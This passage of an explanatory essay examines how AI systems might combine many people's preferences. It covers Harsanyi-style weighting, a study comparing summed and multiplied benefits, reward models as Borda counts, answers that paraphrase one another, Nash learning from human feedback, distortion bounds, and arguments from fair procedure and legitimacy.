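where $P_A(o)$ is the probability Alice gave beforehand to colour $o$, $u_A(o)$ is her utility from what the machine will do if it sees that colour, and the same goes for Bob. To maximise the sum, the machine must choose the best action for each colour separately. So once it sees colour $o$, it should use $w_AP_A(o)$ and $w_BP_B(o)$ as the weights.

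If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's share of the weight rises to 90%. Giving her the whole cake then scores $0.9 \times 30 = 27$ and splitting it scores 20, so the machine gives it all to her. If each had been only 60% sure, giving her the whole cake would score 18, so the machine would split it. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that works like this and tested it in a simple environment in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

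The shifts in weight compound. Suppose Alice gives a 60% chance to each of ten unrelated events, Bob gives each a 40% chance, and all ten happen. Alice's weight is now $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, times Bob's. The machine will give Bob almost no weight from then on, even though he was only slightly less accurate about each event.

Critch wants to make cooperation attractive. If two countries can't agree on how a shared AI should behave, they may build rival systems and race each other, so a policy that both expect to benefit from is valuable. He assumes that each party knows what the other believes and doesn't wish to change its own mind, so the loser has knowingly accepted a bet.

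Most people whose preferences an AI might combine have accepted no such bet. Someone who grew up with false beliefs about medicine may predict badly for the rest of her life, but that is no reason to care less about whether she is in pain. Critch's result is a good guide to what informed parties might agree to, but it is a poor reason to give less weight to people who are wrong. If an AI instead used people's idealised preferences, and those people came to share the same beliefs as they learned more, they would have nothing left to bet on, and the weights could stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

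### Adding up preferences with gaps

Harsanyi's premises include completeness, the axiom with the weakest support from exploitation arguments. Danan and colleagues show that the theorem doesn't need it. They represent each person's preferences, and society's, with a set of utility functions that must all agree before one lottery counts as at least as good as another. If society finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever everyone does, then, subject to a technical condition, each of society's utility functions is a weighted sum of one function from each person's set, with no negative weights.

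The woman choosing between a promotion ($A$), the same promotion with slightly lower pay ($A^-$), and evenings with her children ($B$) has two utility functions. One assigns these options 10, 9 and 2, and the other assigns them 2, 1 and 10, so she has no preference between $B$ and either version of the promotion. Suppose her husband has a single utility function that assigns them 0, 0 and 10. Adding his utilities to each of hers gives the household 10, 9 and 12, and 2, 1 and 20. $B$ is highest in both, so the household prefers the evenings even though she has no preference herself.

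If he cared less and gave $B$ only 4, the sums would be 10, 9 and 6 with her first utility function, and 2, 1 and 14 with her second. The first set ranks $B$ last and the second ranks it first, so the household's ranking would have a gap too. An AI could close the gap by using only one of her utility functions, which the theorem allows. It would send her to the office if it used the first and keep her at home if it used the second. Both choices satisfy the Pareto condition, so an AI required to have a complete ranking would have to decide something that neither her preferences nor her husband's have settled.

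Danan and colleagues also point out that data may only partly identify people's preferences, even if those preferences are complete. A value learner could keep every utility function that fits what a person has said and done, and add these up in the same way. It would then report a gap where it lacked evidence, instead of guessing.

### Do people prefer to add or multiply?

If an AI acts for the public, it may also matter which rule people find reasonable. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compares adding up benefits with multiplying them. Multiplying them, known as the Nash product, is a standard model of bargaining and favours more equal results than adding does.

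Moore and colleagues told participants about three groups of equal size and three health proposals, and asked which was the "best compromise". In one scenario, the proposals would reduce the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
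| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding favours proposal two and multiplying favours proposal three. Other versions concerned waiting times, travel times and years of life. Moore and colleagues generated every scenario of this kind with benefits of 1, 51 or 101, and sampled 18 in which the two rules disagreed. Three people judged each scenario in each of the four versions, giving 216 answers. Different participants saw bar charts, whose area showed the sum, or boxes, whose volume showed the product. Others saw both or neither:

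| Charts | Chose the product's favourite | Chose the sum's favourite | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 | 26 | 25 |
| Volume | 145 | 38 | 33 |
| Both | 158 | 24 | 34 |
| None | 116 | 37 | 63 |

Multiplying won clearly every time, even with the chart that illustrated adding. The result without charts is less secure, because many of those participants may have struggled with the numbers. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 56 of their 132 answers (42%) picked it, while guessing would give 33%. The sample was also unusual, since it was made up of Americans on a paid-task website who had passed a chart-reading test that four in five applicants failed.

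Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to several language models. When the sum and product of utilities favoured different proposals, GPT-4 chose the one with the highest product in 60 to 67 of 72 answers, depending on which calculations the researchers had described to it, and never chose the one with the highest sum. But when both rules favoured the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it only 16 to 26 times out of 40, and did better than chance only when the researchers had described the product. So it wasn't reliably multiplying. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

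The participants may not have been multiplying either. Moore and colleagues also tested a rule that adds up benefits and subtracts a penalty for inequality. At two moderate settings of the penalty, this rule never conflicted with the product in these scenarios, so we can't tell from the answers which of the two rules people followed.

The answers don't conflict with Harsanyi's theorem either. Moore and colleagues note that multiplying benefits ranks options the same way as adding their logarithms. If going from 1 extra year of life to 51 matters more to people than going from 51 to 101, their utilities may be roughly logarithmic, in which case someone who adds up utilities should also choose proposal three. The study described benefits to participants as amounts of money, time and life, not utilities. Every outcome was certain, so the study didn't test the axioms about gambles, which the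 case for adding depends on.

The study does support the view that designers shouldn't add up raw benefits and assume people will see the result as a fair compromise. The two rules rarely disagree in practice. Moore and colleagues found disagreements in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (about 1.5%) in one large data set of moral dilemmas, and in about 1% of cases in two others. They point out, though, that even a small percentage can mean a great many decisions when automated systems make them. But popularity doesn't make a rule right, because a small minority would still have a complaint if most people favoured a rule that ignored it. Participants might also have answered differently if asked which proposal would do the most good, because "best compromise" suggests something each group could accept.

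One advantage of multiplying for a value learner is that nobody has to decide how Ann's units compare with Bob's, because doubling all of her numbers doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the ranking depends on where the scale starts. Suppose the benefits in the table are extra years of life, and everyone can already expect 50 more years. If we multiply each group's total expected years instead of the years gained, proposal two scores $51 \times 151 \times 151$, or about 1.16 million, and proposal three scores $101^3$, or about 1.03 million, so proposal two wins. In bargaining, the usual starting point is what each side would get without a deal, which favours whoever has least to lose if the talks fail.

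## What can voting rules justify when no consistent ranking exists?

A system that has data only on which of two answers each person prefers can neither add up benefits nor multiply them, because the data don't show how large the benefits are. Developers who train language models on human feedback usually have only this kind of data. When people disagree, the reward model's scores determine whose opinion prevails, so fitting the reward model is a way of combining preferences, as Halpern and colleagues point out.

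### Reward models as Borda counts

Under ideal conditions, a reward model ranks answers by the Borda count, which gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks it above another answer. The answer with the most points wins. Suppose three people rank three answers in the order $A$, $B$, $C$, from best to worst, and two people rank them $B$, $C$, $A$.

| Answer | Points against $A$ | Points against $B$ | Points against $C$ | Borda score |
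|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| $B$ | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| $C$ | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

$B$ wins the Borda count, although three of the five people prefer $A$ to $B$. If $C$ had not been among the answers, $A$ would have won by three votes to two. The majorities don't form a cycle, since $A$ beats both $B$ and $C$, and $B$ beats $C$. The Borda count can therefore overrule a majority even when majority voting gives a consistent ranking.

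To see why a reward model gives the same ranking, let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of people who prefer answer $y$ to answer $z$, and count an answer compared with itself as half a win. At the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores $r$, a tiny change in $r(y)$ makes no difference to the probability of the data. For $m$ answers, this gives the condition used earlier for the three voters, that predicted and actual average win rates are equal:

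$$\frac1m\sum_z \sigma\bigl(r(y)-r(z)\bigr) = \frac1m\sum_z P(y \succ z), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The right-hand side ranks the answers by Borda score. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer, since every term increases with $r(y)$. So one answer has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score. In the example, the fitted model predicts that about 42% of people prefer $A$ to $B$, but 60% do.

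Some developers first replace people's opinions on each pair of answers with the majority's opinion, discarding the dissent as noise. An answer's average win rate then depends only on how many majority contests it wins, and ranking answers by that number is the Copeland rule. $A$ wins two contests, $B$ one and $C$ none, so discarding the dissent changes the winner to $A$.

There is still a case for $B$, because nobody ranks it last, while two people rank $A$ last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring answers that many people find acceptable over those with narrower majority support, and report the criticism that it rewards blandness. One could also take the two people who put $C$ between $B$ and $A$ to strongly prefer $B$, but they could express this only because $C$ happened to be available.

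When majorities do form a cycle, well-known rules can disagree completely. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | $A$, $B$, $C$ |
| 4 | $A$, $C$, $B$ |
| 9 | $B$, $C$, $A$ |
| 4 | $C$, $A$, $B$ |
| 2 | $C$, $B$, $A$ |

The Borda scores are 20 for $A$, 24 for $B$ and 25 for $C$, so $C$ wins. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is $C$, and $A$ then beats $B$ by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, $A$ over $B$. That leaves $B$ above $C$ and $C$ above $A$, so $B$ wins. All three rules return a transitive ranking, so wanting a consistent group ranking is no reason to choose one over the others.

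### When a paraphrase changes the winner

In the example with five people, everyone ranks $B$ and $C$ on the same side of $A$. Voting theorists call such options clones. $C$ might be a clumsier paraphrase of $B$. Adding $C$ to the list gives $B$ five wins over $C$ and makes $B$ the overall winner, but it adds no information about how many people prefer $B$'s content to $A$'s.

Clones can also make the majority's choice lose. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, and its supporters split equally between them. If the option with the most first-place votes wins, the group goes to the Indian restaurant, which has 48% of the vote.

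Answers from language models often have clones, which are other answers that express the same idea. Developers usually sample the answers from a model, and it may phrase one idea in a dozen ways. How many versions of each idea are in the data depends on the sampling as well as on what people like.

In 2025 Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proposed giving less weight to answers that have many similar alternatives. Suppose people prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ 60% of the time, $A$ to a third answer $D$ 55% of the time, and $B$ to $D$ 70% of the time. $A$'s winning percentages add up to 115 and $B$'s to 110, so $A$ comes first. Adding a near-copy of $D$ that does equally well against $A$ and $B$ raises the totals to 170 and 180, which puts $B$ first. Under the proposal, $D$ and its copy share the weight that $D$ had alone, which restores the totals of 115 and 110.

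The guarantee assumes that people respond in nearly the same way to nearly identical answers, but the five people above all prefer $B$ to its clumsy paraphrase. If $A$ has half the weight and $B$ and $C$ have a quarter each, $B$'s weighted average is 0.575 and $A$'s is 0.55, so $B$ still wins. Designers must also choose a measure of how close two answers are, and two answers that differ only by the word "not" can look like near-copies.

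Real reward models are also limited because they can't set each answer's score independently. They calculate scores from an answer's features, so a change that raises one answer's score also affects others. If people usually preferred longer answers, a reward model that could detect only length would score the longer of two answers higher even when everyone preferred the shorter one. Real models detect much more than length, but in 2024 Luise Ge and co-authors proved that the same failure can occur in any model that adds up a fixed set of features. In 2026 Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy extended the result to richer models. An unrestricted Borda count always respects unanimous preferences, which is one of the main reasons to trust it. That reason doesn't apply to a reward model that approximates Borda count but doesn't always respect unanimous preferences.

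### Choosing a lottery over answers

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and co-authors proposed in 2024, does without a score for each answer. It keeps the whole table of pairwise preferences and looks for a policy, here meaning the probabilities with which the language model gives each answer. The probability that policy $\pi$ beats policy $\pi'$ is the chance that a random person prefers an answer drawn from $\pi$ to an answer drawn from $\pi'$. The method seeks

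$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. Since an opponent could always copy it, no policy can guarantee more than an even chance, and the best one guarantees exactly that. For a short list of answers, this is a voting rule called maximal lotteries, and a computer can solve it directly. For open-ended text, developers approach the solution by training the model against its own outputs.

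For the three voters with cyclic majorities, $A$ beats $B$, $B$ beats $C$ and $C$ beats $A$, each by two to one. Suppose the policy gives the answers probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Against an opponent who always answers $A$, it gains when it draws $C$ and loses equally when it draws $B$, so it avoids an expected loss only if $c \ge b$. Likewise, it needs $a \ge c$ against $B$ and $b \ge a$ against $C$. Therefore $c \ge b \ge a \ge c$, so each answer has probability one third.

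The Bradley-Terry model gives the same three answers equal scores, so standard training doesn't change the proportions in which the language model produces them. If it originally gave $A$ nine times out of ten, it would still do so, even though nothing about the voters justifies favoring $A$.

When the majorities in a cycle differ in size, the options' probabilities differ too. Among Conitzer and colleagues' 23 voters, $A$ beats $B$ by 1 vote, $B$ beats $C$ by 3 and $C$ beats $A$ by 7. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so $A$ gets 3/11, $B$ 7/11 and $C$ 1/11. $C$, the Borda winner, is therefore the least likely to be chosen.

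Drawing lots like this treats the options in a cycle even-handedly, but it doesn't share outcomes among people. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always selects it. In the five-person example, the model would answer $A$ every time, so the two people who rank $A$ last would always get it. Near-copies also remain a problem. Halpern and colleagues report that exact duplicates don't affect a maximal lottery, but approximate ones can, however close they are.

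### What comparisons can't reveal about welfare

Another way to judge a method is by how well off it leaves people on average. Its distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method selects. A distortion of 5 means people might get only a fifth of the average utility they could have had.

Some loss is unavoidable when the only data are comparisons. Suppose people follow the noisily rational model with $\beta = 10$. One person in a hundred values answer $A$ at 1 and $B$ at 0, while the other ninety-nine value $B$ at 0.002 and $A$ at 0. The first person picks $A$ almost every time, and each of the others picks it 49.5% of the time. Overall, $A$ wins about

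$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.495 \approx 0.50$$

of the comparisons, just as it would if nobody cared. But its average utility is 0.01 and $B$'s is about 0.002. One person wants $A$ five hundred times as much as anyone wants $B$, yet is only about twice as likely to pick their favourite.

With two answers, a coin toss would still do fairly well. If there were many answers like $B$ and only one like $A$, and each person compared a single pair, no method could tell which was which, and people would probably get an answer five times worse than the best. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that with one comparison per person every method has a distortion of at least about $\beta/2$. They also calculate what particular methods achieve. The second column of figures covers training that limits how far the model may move from its original behaviour, as developers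 normally do:

| Method | No limit on change | Limited change |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least $\beta/2$ | at least $\beta/2$ |
| Nash learning | $\beta/2$ | $\beta/2$ |
| Standard reward-model training | at least $\beta$, at most a multiple of $\beta^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or without bound |

These figures are approximations for large $\beta$. The unbounded case arises when the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently. In the limited case, Nash learning is compared with the best policy within the same limit. By this measure it matches the lower bound, so no method can do better.

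The results assume that everyone's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same $\beta$, that comparisons are unlimited, and that the model being trained can adjust its behaviour separately for each prompt. They also assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale, so that averaging them makes sense. People's preferences don't supply such a scale, as the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem showed. The guarantee therefore gives someone a reason to use Nash learning only if they already accept a way of comparing one person's gains with another's.

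Distortion also measures the worst case, and small changes to a method can alter it. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, analyses a version that clips the rewards, and its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". The paper focuses on the mismatch between the answers people compared and those the model gave before training. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so the second is better read as refining the exponential result than as a rival's rebuttal of it.

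Collecting more information from each person could reduce the loss. A single comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one divided between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mixture of preferences in a population. How long people take to answer may also indicate how much they care.

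### Reasons for choosing a rule

A voting rule can be justified without assuming that the public has a consistent preference. One way is to argue from axioms, which are conditions that a rule should meet. Many axioms address a complaint that someone could make about the result. For example, anonymity requires that it make no difference who cast which vote, which addresses the complaint that some people count for more than others. Arguing from such axioms to a rule is not circular, because a person can accept an axiom, such as that paraphrases shouldn't affect the outcome, without having any particular rule in mind.

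But satisfying one axiom often means giving up something else desirable. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating an answer out of 10, with true opinions of 3, 6 and 6. If the system takes the average, the first person can rate the answer 0 and pull the result down from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 they think it deserves. If it takes the median, the result is 6 whatever rating the first person gives. The median gives people no reason to exaggerate, but it ignores how strongly a minority objects. Even anonymity is open to question, since designers might want to give more weight to people who know the subject.

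Another aim is proportional treatment, which in the five-person example would mean following the three people 60% of the time and the other two 40%. In 2025 Daniel Halpern and co-authors proposed fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed rates. For the cyclic voters, three models could each represent one voter's ranking and be used equally often. The models need not correspond to real people, because a population with circular tastes could have produced the same rates. A developer could sample among the models, show the user several answers, or select the model that suits the user best.

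Proportional sharing works well for requests for a poem or a view on a disputed question, but badly for dangerous requests. If 5% of people thought a model should help someone track a former partner's phone, then under strict proportionality the model would help one time in twenty. Proportional sharing therefore needs some other principle to determine which questions it applies to.

### Who chooses the axioms?

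The five-person example will lead people to reject the Borda count if they think an option that majorities prefer to every other should win, but people who think widely acceptable answers should win may keep the Borda count and reject that axiom. To settle the disagreement by voting, they would first have to agree on a voting rule, which is the same kind of disagreement again. Gabriel acknowledges this problem, writing that letting people vote on principles for AI raises "the prospect of regress".

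One response is that people can agree on an axiom without agreeing on why it's right. A believer in majority rule may object to counting paraphrases because ten versions of an answer don't amount to ten supporters, while someone who wants to maximise welfare may object because an extra paraphrase makes nobody better off. Gabriel, following Rawls, calls this an overlapping consensus. It can stop the regress for the axioms it covers, because nobody needs to vote on them.

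Agreement on voting axioms may be shallower than it looks. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed substantially over what the principles meant. Voting axioms are much more exact, so people who accept one in the abstract may withdraw their support when they see that it makes $A$ win instead of $B$.

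A second response is to avoid choosing a rule unless the choice matters. Borda, Copeland and Nash learning disagree about $A$ and $B$ in the five-person example, but none of them selects $C$, so a system could safely discard $C$ without settling which rule is best. How informative this agreement is depends on which rules are compared. The rules could disagree about almost anything if one of them let a single person decide, and they would agree too easily if all were close relatives of the Borda count. Designers therefore need some axioms to draw up the list, though weak ones such as anonymity and unanimity may be enough. For the 23 voters, three reasonable rules choose three different winners, so comparing them doesn't help to decide among those winners.

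The remaining response is to choose the voting rule by a fair procedure. One can still ask who chose the procedure, but that question matters only if someone has a complaint about the choice. Two people who can't agree on a film can toss a coin, and neither can reasonably insist on first tossing another coin to decide whether to toss coins. A procedure that treats people fairly can be good enough to act on, even if others would have been equally good.

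### Fair procedure as a ground of its own

A fair procedure can justify a decision to someone who thinks the decision is wrong. A resident who wanted a swimming pool may accept the town's decision to build a library because she had the same say as everyone else. This can hold even if the decision isn't coherent with earlier ones. If the town changes its mind next year by the same procedure, the reversal isn't unfair, though it may be expensive.

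Gabriel argues that this is the right kind of justification for AI. Even if someone discovered the true moral theory, evidence and argument alone would probably not persuade everyone else, and building the theory into powerful machines would impose it on those who disagreed. People could instead look for principles to govern AI in particular, without settling their wider disagreements.

He considers several ways to find them. Human rights have supporters in many traditions, some of whom think life is sacred while others think rights promote welfare. But the widely supported rights against violence leave most questions open, and rights to goods and services, which give more guidance, have less support. The doctrine was also designed for relations between people and states, so someone has to work out what it requires of a machine.

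Another method is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing their own beliefs or place in society. The answer depends on how they would reason there. Suppose one policy gives nine people 10 units of benefit and a tenth person nothing, while another gives all ten people 6. Harsanyi's chooser, who has an equal chance of being anyone and is neutral about risk, prefers the first because its average benefit is 9 rather than 6. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil might instead favour whoever is worst off, in which case they would choose the second. The veil prevents people from favouring themselves, but it doesn't determine which of these attitudes they would take. The agreement it describes is also hypothetical.

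Actual voting and public debate have the advantage that people take part, which Gabriel thinks can give a decision legitimacy, a right to be obeyed that goes beyond the decision's merits. In reply to the regress, he suggests that public discussion could expose the weaknesses of rival proposals and build support for the best. Most constitutions come about this way, rarely with a proof that their voting rule is correct. But discussion favours people with time, education and confidence, and a majority may endorse something unjust. Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, given how many injustices people have accepted in the past.

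None of these methods is neutral, because they all assume that people are free and equal. Someone who believes that priests or experts should rule has no reason to accept the methods as fair. But many people who disagree about religion, welfare and liberty do share this assumption, so the methods require less agreement than a complete ranking of outcomes would.

Conitzer and colleagues propose a technical form of the procedure, in which a jury ranks the answers to each prompt and a stated rule combines the jurors' rankings before the reward model is fitted. They suggest choosing jurors at random, as for citizens' assemblies, or by election. In ordinary training, one person may rank the answers to each prompt, and the fitting method combines different people's rankings without anyone choosing a rule. Stating the rule would let critics examine it and demand another.

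They also describe a system that would learn to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then hold a simulated vote among a representative sample of them. This would be far cheaper, but it weakens the claim to legitimacy, because the people it represents would not have voted. The predictions are also likely to be worst for groups that gave little feedback. Conitzer and colleagues also worry that someone could remove inconvenient opinions under the pretext of correcting people's answers for psychological biases.

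### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles and negotiated by all stakeholders. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user without harming others. People who could never agree on how to rank all possible outcomes may find it much easier to agree on rules like these.

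Developers often ask the people who compare answers which one is more helpful or less harmful, which is a different question from what they want for themselves. Suppose most people say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories. Their answers are good evidence of what readers enjoy, but they don't settle whether the model should reproduce them. A negotiated standard might give copyright holders a veto. Likewise, if most people don't notice that a joke demeans a minority, counting everyone's judgment equally will teach the model that the joke is harmless.

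On this view, a voting rule is a way to apply a standard, and the best rule can depend on the question. The Borda count might do for choosing between two explanations of photosynthesis, while a rule for judging harassment might give more weight to people who have experienced it. Whoever classifies the cases has considerable power, so the negotiation has to cover that classification too.

People may also fail to agree. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that an AI could then follow norms that people would hypothetically agree on, but such norms lack the legitimacy of a real agreement, and someone must again decide how the imaginary parties reason. The paper also suggests that each group can have its own system when that system has little effect on outsiders, which is a good answer for study aids and recipe planners. For systems that can seriously harm outsiders, it offers only the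 hope that people will negotiate to avoid at least the worst outcomes, for instance by agreeing on minimum safety standards.

Fairness also depends on the starting position. A company that can release its system without anyone's permission has little to lose if talks fail, so an agreement might leave everyone better off than no agreement and still reflect only bargaining power. The paper therefore leans towards a stricter test, that the standards should be justifiable to each person on grounds no one could reasonably reject. This protects weaker parties better, but people will also disagree about what is reasonable.

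Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Gabriel, develop the approach further in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). They object that a ranking records what people prefer but not why. If one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, a voting rule can only weigh the two rankings against each other. If the first group says that free speech helps people find the truth, and the second says that abuse drives people out of the conversation, each can answer the other's argument. They think writing values down as ordinary text doesn't solve the problem, because a vague principle leaves too much to the model's interpretation.

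They propose "thick models of value", which would record the reasons behind values and distinguish them from passing tastes, addictions and the effects of social pressure. They also want faster renegotiation, because regulation can take years or decades while technology changes quickly. They acknowledge the work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

Recording people's reasons for their preferences would make negotiation better informed, and might reveal agreements that rankings alone don't show. But someone would have to decide which wishes count as values. A man who spends every evening playing an online game may be addicted, or may care about the friends he plays with. If designers classify his wish to play as an addiction before the negotiation starts, he loses his say without a vote, so a fair procedure has to let him challenge the classification.
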